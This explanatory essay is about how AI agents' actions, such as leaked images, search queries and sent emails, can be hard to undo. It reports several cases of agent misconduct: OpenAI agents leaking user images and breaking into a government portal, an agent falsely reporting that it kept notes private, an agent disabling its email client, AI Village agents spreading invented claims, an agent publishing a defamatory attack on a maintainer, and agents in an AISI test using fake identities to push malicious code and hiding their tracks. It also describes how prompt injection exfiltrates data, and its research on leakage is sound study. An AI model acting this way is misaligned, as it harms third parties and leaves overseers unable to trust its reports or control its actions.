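On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. Reuters first reported this (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). OpenAI wrote in its notice that this was "not an appropriate use of this data" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*).

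Most reports give the number as 53 images. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) treats it as unclear whether 53 was the number of images or the number of users, who might each have uploaded several images.

The agents apparently found the images in OpenAI's own training data, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from people who had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times says these people agreed to this, but it was the default setting. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless an administrator opts in, so that data should not have been among the material the agents posted. But a business's agent can leak data it has access to even if that data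 was never used for training, as Conrad Stosz of the research group Transluce pointed out to Mills.

Before training, OpenAI removes account details, and a filter then strips out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI said it couldn't link the images back to accounts. That gives users some protection if the images get out, but it also makes the leak harder to deal with. OpenAI presumably can't tell the owners that their images were online, and an owner who asks about a particular picture may not get an answer.

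The images may still identify people. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Seetharaman and colleagues that anonymised data might contain personal details. A photograph can show a face or a house number. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images identified real people or when the agents had posted them.

The images were on other companies' servers, so OpenAI had to ask those companies to remove them. By the time of the announcement, the companies had removed most of the images, but some were still available to anyone who had the link, and OpenAI was still trying to have them removed.

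OpenAI described the links as not publicly listed. On most hosting sites, an unlisted image doesn't appear in public galleries or search results, but anyone with its address can open it without a password. The Brussels Times reported that the links were not publicly accessible, a stronger claim than OpenAI's. Probably few strangers, and possibly none, came across the images. The removals don't show whether anyone did, but the hosting companies' access logs might.

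The images were probably online for weeks. The agents posted them before OpenAI introduced new safeguards in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI didn't know about the posts at the time, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026), so it couldn't start asking for removals. Finding out what agents have released can also be a huge job. By early October, OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity of various kinds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). OpenAI had found 53 by late September, and that number could still grow.

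### Returning privileged documents

Lawyers dealt with mistaken disclosures long before AI agents existed, and some of their remedies appear to undo a disclosure. In a US lawsuit, each side gives the other its relevant documents but may hold back confidential communications with its own lawyers, which are called privileged. In a case with half a million documents, someone will occasionally hand over a privileged one by accident.

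Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) preserves the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent, the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. A related procedural rule requires the recipient, once notified, to return, set aside or destroy the document and any copies. The recipient must also try to retrieve it from anyone else who received it, and may not use it until the court settles any dispute over the privilege.

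This nearly restores the original legal position. The document is privileged again, and the other side can't present it as evidence. The remedy works for much the same reason as changing a password does. The most important use of the document would be in court, and the judge controls what the court accepts.

But the opposing lawyer may have read that the company would settle for $2 million, and no judge can make the lawyer forget it. Courts occasionally remove the lawyer from the case. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007), the California Supreme Court upheld the disqualification of a legal team and its experts after they read and used notes belonging to the other side's lawyers.

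Rule 502(b) also covers only disclosures in federal proceedings or to federal agencies, so it wouldn't apply if a company's agent emailed its lawyer's advice to a supplier. Even where the rule applies, a company that let an agent send files without any check for privileged material might struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure.

### Injunctions over trade secrets

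Trade secret law might help the wholesaler more. In US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A list of customers' prices can qualify. The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that somebody acquired by accident or mistake, if they learned it was a trade secret before they materially changed their position. So the wholesaler has a good reason to tell the customer at once. If the customer still uses the spreadsheet, the wholesaler can ask a court for damages and an injunction forbidding its use.

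An injunction can stop a company from copying a formula because a factory that uses the formula leaves evidence, but it is much harder to enforce against a buyer who bargains with more confidence. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a US appeals court accepted that a manager moving to a rival drinks company could hardly avoid relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. It upheld an order keeping him out of the new job for several months, until the plans were largely out of date. Like the California court, it kept someone away from decisions because it couldn't erase what they knew.

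If the agent had posted the spreadsheet on the open web, its contents might have lost trade secret protection. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a federal court found that documents posted on the internet for ten days were no longer trade secrets. A California appeals court was less strict in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), reasoning that a posting might not destroy a secret if it was obscure or brief enough that the information didn't become generally known. Under that approach, a spreadsheet posted at an unlisted link that the owner quickly takes down would have a fair chance of remaining a trade secret. The owner could still recover damages in some cases, but these would compensate for the leak without restoring secrecy, and the owner would have to show what the leak had cost.

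### Breach notification

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies on notification instead. An organisation that discovers a personal data breach must notify the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must also tell those affected without undue delay. When contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement.

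Notifying people that their data has leaked doesn't retrieve it. The notice's value depends largely on whether the recipient can block the use of what leaked. They can change a leaked password the same evening. If their diagnosis has leaked, they can prepare for awkward conversations, complain to the regulator and perhaps claim compensation, but they can't stop people from knowing it.

Notice also helps less when it comes late. According to Seetharaman and colleagues, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal in June 2026. He said OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a general government inbox. The GDPR doesn't govern that case, but three months would have been plenty of time for somebody to misuse a leaked credential.

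The GDPR also has an exception for encrypted data. If the people who obtained the data can't read it, the organisation need not inform the individuals concerned. Whoever has the copies can't learn their contents as long as the key stays secret.

### Patent grace periods

Patent law sets deadlines for applying. An inventor can patent only something new, and publishing an invention before applying can make it no longer new, even if the inventor published it. For example, if an agent includes a full description of an unpatented pump in a company newsletter published on 1 March 2026, the company may lose the chance to patent the pump if it hasn't already applied.

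In the United States, the company has a year from that date to file a patent application, and if it files in time, its own disclosure doesn't count against the pump's novelty. But competitors have still read about the pump, and they can start designing around the patent before it exists.

In Europe, the company probably lost its chance to patent the invention on the day the newsletter went out. The European Patent Convention treats an invention as known if it was available to the public in any way before the filing date. The main exception is for disclosures that result from an "evident abuse" in relation to the applicant, and even then the applicant must file within six months. In case T 585/92, Brazil's patent office had published an application early by mistake, and a board of the European Patent Office held that this was not an evident abuse because nobody had meant any harm. An agent's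 misjudged newsletter is much more like that mistake than like a theft, so it is unlikely to qualify for the exception.

The company could take the newsletter down within the hour, but that might not help. Under European patent law, an invention loses its novelty if a member of the public could have read the description, even if nobody did.

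## How actions that only seem to read can disclose data

A web search can disclose information even though it seems only to retrieve it. The agent has to send a request to get results, and whoever runs the server can keep that request.

Suppose Harrow Foods secretly plans to buy a rival, Pell Dairy. An analyst at Harrow asks an agent whether the competition authorities would allow the deal. The agent reads the board paper on the company's drive, then searches the web for "Harrow Foods Pell Dairy merger competition approval". The search company's server logs those words, the time, and a network address or account that may point to Harrow. The search has disclosed the plan to another company, even though nobody at Harrow sent a message.

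Other actions that seem only to read also send something:

| What the agent does | What it sends | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a web page | The page's full address, including any search terms or names in it | The website, and often its analytics provider |
| Searches | The query | The search company and any firm that passes the query on |
| Loads an image | The image's address | The server that stores the image, which may not belong to the site showing it |
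| Asks an outside service to translate a contract | The whole contract | The translation company and perhaps its suppliers |
| Clicks a filter in an online shop | The choice of filter | The shop |

Under the HTTP standard, an ordinary page request counts as "safe" because the sender isn't asking the server to change anything. This definition doesn't cover confidentiality, and servers routinely log such requests.

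A request also reaches its commit point almost as soon as the agent makes it, because the agent usually needs the results to continue. Once the query is in someone else's log, Harrow is in the same position as the wholesaler with its spreadsheet.

### The same search in two sessions

Now suppose the newspapers have been speculating about a merger, and a student's agent reads the articles and makes the same search. It discloses nothing secret, because everything in the query came from the news. The two searches differ only in what each agent had read beforehand.

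One test for disclosure is whether the agent would have sent the same request if the private document had said something else. If so, the request reveals nothing about the document. The strict version of this condition, which computer scientists call noninterference, requires that changing the secret not change anything an outsider can observe. Harrow's agent fails the test because it would have searched for a different company if the board paper had named a different target.

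By this test, a query can disclose a secret without containing it. Suppose Harrow's agent searches only for "Pell Dairy annual accounts", and an observer can tell that the search came from Harrow. Beforehand, the observer thinks there is a 1% chance that Harrow is planning a bid. Companies planning a bid make such a search in a given week with a probability of 50%, and other companies with a probability of 0.5%. After seeing the search, the observer should put the chance of a bid at

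(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 50%.

If the search came through an AI provider's shared servers, the observer might learn only that someone was interested in Pell, which is much less useful.

A check that looks at each call separately can't tell Harrow's session from the student's. To tell them apart, a check needs a record of what the agent has read. OpenAI describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which checks whether an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and prompts the agent to find another way. Safe Url covers links, as well as searches and page visits by the company's Deep Research agent.

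Copied text is fairly easy to detect, but the search for Pell's accounts would be much harder to detect because it repeats only a company's name from the board paper. A very cautious check could flag every search the agent makes after opening the paper, but the analyst would soon tire of the warnings. Harrow might do better to have a separate agent, with no access to the paper, collect general material on dairy mergers first.

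### Accidental oversharing

In September 2025, website owners began finding what looked like private ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, a tool that lists the searches in which their sites appeared. TechSpot reports that consultants Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić traced the entries to a fault in one version of ChatGPT's input box. The fault made the chatbot search the web for nearly every prompt and add a ChatGPT page's address before the user's text. Google treated parts of that address as search words, so sites that ranked highly for words such as "openai" could see the prompts.

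Packer counted about 200 entries, some of them very personal, according to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*. He wasn't completely certain that they were ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI said it had fixed an error affecting a small number of searches, but it didn't confirm his account. If he is right, prompts that people thought they were sending only to OpenAI also reached Google and strangers who ran websites, and the people who wrote them had no way to remove the entries.

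That was a software fault, but agents also overshare when the software works correctly. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, gave agents 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Each user's message mixed facts the task required with facts it didn't. For example, a user who wants glucose test strips might mention both diabetes and a recent divorce. The shop can hardly avoid learning about the diabetes, but it doesn't need to know about the divorce. An agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product meant for divorced people.

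On Amazon, agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o in the Browser-Use framework openly revealed irrelevant facts 905 times through clicks and other navigation, and 182 times through typed text. On eBay, they did so 28 times through navigation and 58 times through text. The balance evidently depends on the site. A filter that checked only typed text would have missed most of the disclosures on Amazon. All three models in the study are older OpenAI models, so the counts may not hold for current agents.

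Roh and colleagues also tried telling the agent not to use irrelevant information. In a small test with 13 shoppers, disclosures per 100 actions rose from 59 to 86, perhaps because the instruction drew the model's attention to those details. Deleting the irrelevant facts before the agent started worked better, because the agent can't reveal what it never received. In one setting, its success rate also rose by 17.9 percentage points.

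### What a series of searches reveals

Harrow's agent would probably make dozens of searches, and an observer could put them together. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much the combined searches reveal. They built 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to combine a fictional company's documents with material from the web. A second language model saw only the web queries, in order, and tried to work out the company's private facts.

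In one example, the agent searches twice for how much a company's online traffic grew in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in the company's files and uses that figure in its next search, which is about something else. The observer can guess that 15% was the number the agent was looking for.

Across six openly available models, the observer got at least one private fact wholly or partly right in 9.7% to 42.9% of runs. An instruction to protect private information cut the rate for Google's Gemma 4 from 9.7% to 1.9%, but did nothing for StepFun's model, which stayed at about 40%. Gurung and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways:

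| Version of the model | Tasks fully solved | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| With a privacy instruction | 44.5% | 25.5% |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve the tasks and avoid leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with all names removed from its searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training for success alone made leaks more common, partly because the model searched more. The model trained for both goals also searched more than the original, but it named the company in 17% of its queries instead of 43%. So an agent can learn to word its searches carefully and still keep most of its usefulness. A developer who rewards only finished tasks is likely to get an agent that leaks more.

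These rates come from a stress test. The tasks gave agents a reason to put private facts into searches, and the observer saw every query from one task with nobody else's mixed in. A real search company might have to pick Harrow's queries out of millions. But the rates also depend on how capable the observer is. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced the first observer on 100 of the tasks, it found leaks in 52% of the original model's runs, compared with 38% before. Logs can last for years, so a better model may extract facts from today's queries that no current model can.

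### Induced leakage and OpenAI's link check

An attacker can also cause a disclosure. A language model receives web pages and its user's instructions as text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a page or an email and hopes that the agent follows them. One aim is to make the agent request a web address that contains private data. The attacker runs the server at that address and reads the data in its log. The user may not notice, because software often loads images and link previews in the background.

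OpenAI's post *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) explains how the company tries to prevent this. OpenAI judged that restricting the agent to a list of well-known sites would be insufficient, for two reasons. Many reputable sites have links that immediately forward the visitor elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. A strict list also blocks much of the ordinary web, and people who see constant warnings learn to click through them.

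A trusted list would not have helped Harrow either, because its agent sent the query to a well-known search engine that worked as it should.

OpenAI's rule applies to the exact web address rather than the whole site. The company keeps an index of public addresses, compiled by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If an address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. If not, the software directs the agent to another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

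This check doesn't require working out what the agent has read. An address that the crawler found independently is very unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. But the agent's choice of which address to open can still depend on those secrets. If Harrow's agent opens ten public pages about Pell Dairy in an afternoon, every address could pass the check, and Pell's website would still have a record of the visits. OpenAI promises only to stop an agent from quietly leaking data through the address itself, and presents the check as one layer among several.

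The rule also produces some false alarms, because a page that went online this morning or a document shared by private link won't be in a public index. Users will see fewer warnings than they would with a short list of trusted sites, but they may still learn to dismiss them.

### Contextual integrity

Harrow tells some outsiders about its plan, including its lawyers and its bank. The search company is a different kind of recipient, but a label such as "confidential" on the board paper doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

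In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting where it takes place. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five things that define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes. Changing one of them can make a proper flow improper. In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), patients expect to share medical data with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer.

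In Harrow's case, the lawyers receive the plan under a duty of confidence. The search company receives the same type of information under its ordinary terms of service, which probably allow it to keep and analyse queries. An agent that follows this approach has to know who will receive a request, which is difficult when a link forwards it or a website shares data with an analytics firm.

The theory is less useful where people haven't settled on a norm. Employees have typed work problems into search engines for decades, and many companies have never said which searches are acceptable. The theory is also easiest to apply to one flow of information at a time, so people using it can miss what a series of searches reveals.

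### How often agents leak

Leakage tests have to turn such norms into a pass or a fail. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that AI institutes and government offices from eight countries ran with the European Commission. The part on sensitive information tested two unnamed models on nearly 80 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained planted instructions. In the rest, the agent could leak information by accident, such as when a user asks it to post some tweets from a file and one of them contains a password.

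Human reviewers passed about 35% of the runs. The other 65% include runs in which the agent leaked data, but also runs in which it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate its tools. In English, around 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. The institutes ran each task once per model and language, with simulated tools, and were mainly interested in how to test agents. The reviewers disagreed about some norms, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

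The Singaporean and Korean institutes then looked only at ordinary work with no attacker. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three unnamed models 12 office and customer-service tasks. Each institute ran every task ten times per model on its own test system. Depending on the model, the system and the set of tasks, 15% to 58% of runs were fully correct and fully safe. This figure, too, mixes leaks with other mistakes. One model scored 35% on Singapore's tasks in the Korean system, but it handled the data safely in 98% of those runs, and most of its failures came from incomplete work. When only data handling was counted, 37% to 100% of runs were fully safe.

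The institutes found that an agent's success at a task was a poor guide to whether it had leaked data. In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop is late asks who the supplier is and what it charges. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models handled the delivery question perfectly every time but also broke at least one data-handling rule every time. The third model broke none. In another task, an agent told a customer about internal notes that marked the customer as a risk, then reported that it had kept the notes private. A principal who relies on the agent's own account may therefore never learn of a leak.

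*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates, from tests of 12 combinations of recent models and frameworks on 936 tasks. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent sends the hiring manager details from a confidential background check. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. These agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so the leaks didn't come from general incompetence. But Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so the rates are useful for comparing agents but would greatly overstate leaks in an average office.

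They also ran every task five times. If each task had the same 32.5% chance of a leak on every run, Claude Code with Opus 5 would have leaked at least once on 86% of the tasks (1 − 0.675^5). It actually did so on 46%, so the leaks were concentrated in certain tasks, and a company that tests its own workflows has a reasonable chance of finding the risky ones. One run without a leak isn't enough to show that a task is safe, though, because about 14% of the tasks leaked only on a later attempt.

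On average, the agents leaked 17% of the credit card details and 29% of the US social security numbers they should have protected, but 77% of the booking details and 85% of the personal preferences. A card number looks secret wherever it appears, but the agent has to work out from everything else it has read that this recipient shouldn't see a hotel booking or the name of a dairy company.

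## What a sent message changes for the people who receive it

A message that reveals no secret and promises nothing can still waste people's time, mislead them, offend them or damage someone's reputation. Suppose a construction company's agent finds two invoices for $4,180 from the same supplier. It emails the supplier's head office that Dana, the account manager, appears to have billed twice for one delivery. Head office opens an investigation, suspends Dana's access to the billing system and asks two colleagues for her records. That afternoon, someone at the construction company discovers there were two deliveries of the same size and writes to apologise.

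Head office can restore Dana's access in minutes. But several people have lost most of a day, two colleagues know that she was under suspicion, and Dana may not want to deal with the construction company again. If the investigators have noticed something else odd in her records, they will probably look into it despite the apology.

Lost time is the easiest of these effects to measure. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) reports a sharp increase in promotional emails that seem to come from people telling an AI system to find 500 writers and send each a customised message. If each recipient spends a minute on the message, that takes more than eight hours of other people's time. An apology to all 500 would take another eight, so if the message was only mildly annoying, the sender may do better not to send one.

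### Undo send and message recall

When a user clicks "send" in Gmail, Gmail waits before sending the message. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds as the available delays. If the user clicks "undo" in that time, the message isn't sent. After that, Gmail can't recall it, as the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains. Undo send therefore only postpones the commit point. An agent that sends through Gmail's programming interface doesn't get this delay unless its developer adds one.

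After the pause, the sender's mail server passes a copy to the recipient's server. The copy may travel through several relays, according to the IETF's 2025 draft of the email standard. Once the receiving server accepts the message, that server is responsible for it. The standard has no command for taking a message back, and the sender has no access to the recipient's mailbox.

Message recall can remove a sent email from the recipient's mailbox when one company runs both mailboxes. In the version described in Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023), the sender's copy of Outlook sends each recipient a special recall message. Microsoft's software intercepts it, permanently deletes the original email from the recipient's mailbox and then discards the recall message. A recall counts as successful if the software deletes the email, even if the recipient has already read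 it. Microsoft puts the success rate above 90%, compared with 40% to 50% for an older version that ran on the recipient's own computer.

For years, message recall worked only within one organisation. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* announced that an organisation could let another recall messages from its mailboxes, with release due to finish by early September. The feature is off by default, and the receiving organisation has to list each sender it trusts. A company might set this up with its law firm, but a stranger who gets an unexpected email from an agent almost certainly won't have. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) confirms that senders can't recall messages sent to Gmail and other services outside Microsoft 365.

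| Where the message is | What the sender can do |
|---|---|
| Waiting in Gmail's "undo send" period | Cancel it, so that nobody receives it |
| In a colleague's Exchange Online mailbox | Recall it, unless the organisation has turned recall off |
| In another organisation's Exchange Online mailbox | Recall it only if that organisation has listed the sender's as trusted |
| In a mailbox with another provider | Ask the recipient to delete it |
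| In a copy that a recipient forwarded by hand | Ask whoever has it to delete it |

Recall can also be a poor remedy for a false message. At launch, Microsoft's new version didn't notify recipients that a message had been removed. If the construction company could have recalled its email about Dana, an investigator who had already read it would still have suspected her, but could no longer have checked the text against the invoices.

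Agents can try to undo an email in odd ways. *Agents of Chaos*, a report on 11 case studies, describes an agent that was trying to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its entire email client instead, without reliably checking whether the sensitive information was gone.

### The AI Village emails

A message can cause offence without containing any error. AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals, and lets the public watch. On 25 December 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and one agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, decided to thank famous programmers.

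In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's logs. The agent found an email address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the data behind a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrote him six paragraphs of praise, sent them, and checked that its sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59. Pike published an expletive-filled response, saying he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry.

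Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, complained too. According to the project's own summary, which It's FOSS quotes in *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents took the goal to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers.

Pike resented getting thanks from a machine, whether or not the email was accurate, so a correction would not have helped, and an apology written by the same machine would probably have made things worse. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, said that the emails probably wasted little time but that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. The team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. If the people who run an agent can't predict which messages will offend, they can't easily write a rule that allows only the harmless ones.

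AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Some promoted a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, replied and turned the tool down. An agent told the others that the reply "validated" their work, and over dozens of emails this grew into a claim that Heifer was using the tool around the world.

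Most of the 300 emails contained false statements, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Any charity that received the claim about Heifer had some reason to think a respected organisation had endorsed the tool. Heifer was also a counterparty, even though the false emails about it went to other people.

### How far a correction repairs a false message

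People often keep using information after they learn it was wrong. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a well-known experiment, participants read a series of statements about a warehouse fire. An early statement suggested that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly, and a later one corrected it. When asked about the fire afterwards, many participants still reasoned as if the materials had been there. This happens even among people who remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*.

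False claims about a person may be easier to correct. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 301 people in the United States read 27 statements about a fictional man named John. Most were dull, such as that he sang in the car. The researchers divided the participants into three groups of about 100:

- One group read that John had an affair with his best friend's wife, and six statements later read that he had not.
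- Another group read about the affair and never saw a retraction.
- A control group read something neutral in place of the affair.

All three groups also read that John and his wife had seen a marriage therapist, which made the affair more plausible to those who had read about it. Participants then rated how likeable John was and answered questions about him. If a retraction works completely, the people who read it should judge John as the control group does.

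The other two experiments used the same method with different accusations. Participants still held the retracted accusation against John in one of the three experiments, but discounted it completely in two. That is encouraging for Dana, but the participants had no history with John and no reason to suspect him. Mickelberg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which retractions worked less well. A mistaken psychiatric diagnosis kept affecting how people judged a patient after a clear retraction, and a corrected allegation still hurt a politician among supporters of the opposing party. If Dana's managers already distrusted her, the apology might do her less good.

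Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that corrections reduce the influence of false information without entirely removing it, but their estimates of how much remains differ widely. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of *r* = −0.05, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 or −1 the strongest possible. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice in any one person. In 2017, Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues analyzed a different set of studies and put the remaining effect at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, which is large. Because the estimates are so far apart, the average is a poor guide to any particular email, and it is more useful to know what makes a correction work.

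A correction works better when it offers another explanation for what happened. In the warehouse experiments, telling people that the fire was arson can eliminate the effect, apparently because it fills the gap that the retraction leaves in the story. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, says that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse after a delay or after people had seen the claim several times.

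So the construction company is well placed to correct its own mistake if it acts quickly. "Please disregard our earlier email" would be a weak correction, because head office would still wonder why there were two identical invoices. The company would do better to explain that the invoices were for separate deliveries on 12 and 19 February, and that the software treated them as duplicates because the amounts matched.

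Corrections can also wear off. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that belief in false headlines fell after a correction and then partly recovered, though it stayed below belief in uncorrected ones. Corrections that gave both the false detail and the true one lasted best. But *Debriefing works* reports that a week after a detailed debriefing, participants believed false news stories less than they had at first. Some still remembered the events but no longer believed they had happened.

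These participants all saw the correction because the researchers showed it to them. Outside a laboratory, many people who see a false claim never see the correction. If 1,000 people read and believe a false post, 400 of them see the correction, and it fully persuades 300 of those, then 700 people still believe the post at least in part.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution and show that they understand it. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented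 details as fact.

The agent later apologised in the GitHub discussion and in a new post, but the attack stayed online. In a follow-up, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's post, not where people had read his account or the full discussion. His sample was informal, but it is consistent with many readers never seeing the other side.

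Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the attack in a story containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site admitted that they came from an AI tool and withdrew the story, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. MJ Rathbun could not have removed the story by deleting its own post.

The person who ran the agent eventually came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's copy of *The Operator Came Forward* (2026), another of Shambaugh's posts, includes the operator's statement. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional", and it ran for six more days.

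Nobody can verify that statement. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator was behind it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The damage to him is much the same in each case.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but he asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, because he wanted a public record of what had happened. Deleting a harmful message can hurt its target if it removes the evidence the target needs to respond.

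### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents deceiving strangers during a test in July 2026. It had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge, with 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

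In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent other people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

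AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its first security alert. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, which seems fair if harm means compromised software. But the maintainer had to deal with a group of invented people, and a member of the public took the time to open the suspicious code in an isolated environment. The maintainer may reasonably trust the next newcomer a little less, even if that person is genuine.

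The test doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." It is also unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

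### People send bad emails too

The case for treating agents differently from people rests on how many messages agents send, how fast they send them and who is responsible for the results. People have always sent rude, false and unwanted messages, and for someone who receives just one, it may make little difference whether a person or an agent wrote it.

A person who spends five minutes customising each of 500 emails needs about 42 hours, which is a good reason not to do it. An agent can run the same campaign from one instruction, but the recipients still lose eight hours in total. Ordinary spam also takes little effort to send, but it is usually easy to recognise. Sloan complains that each email of the new kind is written to connect the sender's project with the recipient's own work, so it takes longer to dismiss.

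The faster an agent sends messages, the more go out before anyone notices a problem. The AI Weirdness post *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes six emails arriving from an agent within a minute. At that rate, an agent would send 360 messages in an hour, while a person writing one every ten minutes would send six. Some agents are slower. The one that wrote to Pike clicked through Gmail and took about a quarter of an hour for each thank-you note, roughly as long as a person might.

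The most important difference is accountability. An employee who sends an abusive email has a name, a manager and a reputation to protect, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator never gave a name. According to Willison, some people blamed Anthropic for the AI Village emails because they carried its model's name, although the company had no part in the experiment. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that because people create agents and give them tasks, "people have to take responsibility for that".

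Anonymous harassment is much older than AI, though, and in one respect agents are easier to manage than people. AI Village changed the instructions for all its agents in a day, and at first they seemed to comply. No company could retrain a thousand employees that quickly. But agents can still disobey an instruction, and Willison pointed out that an agent with free use of a computer could sign up for a new email account even if its operators disabled the old one.

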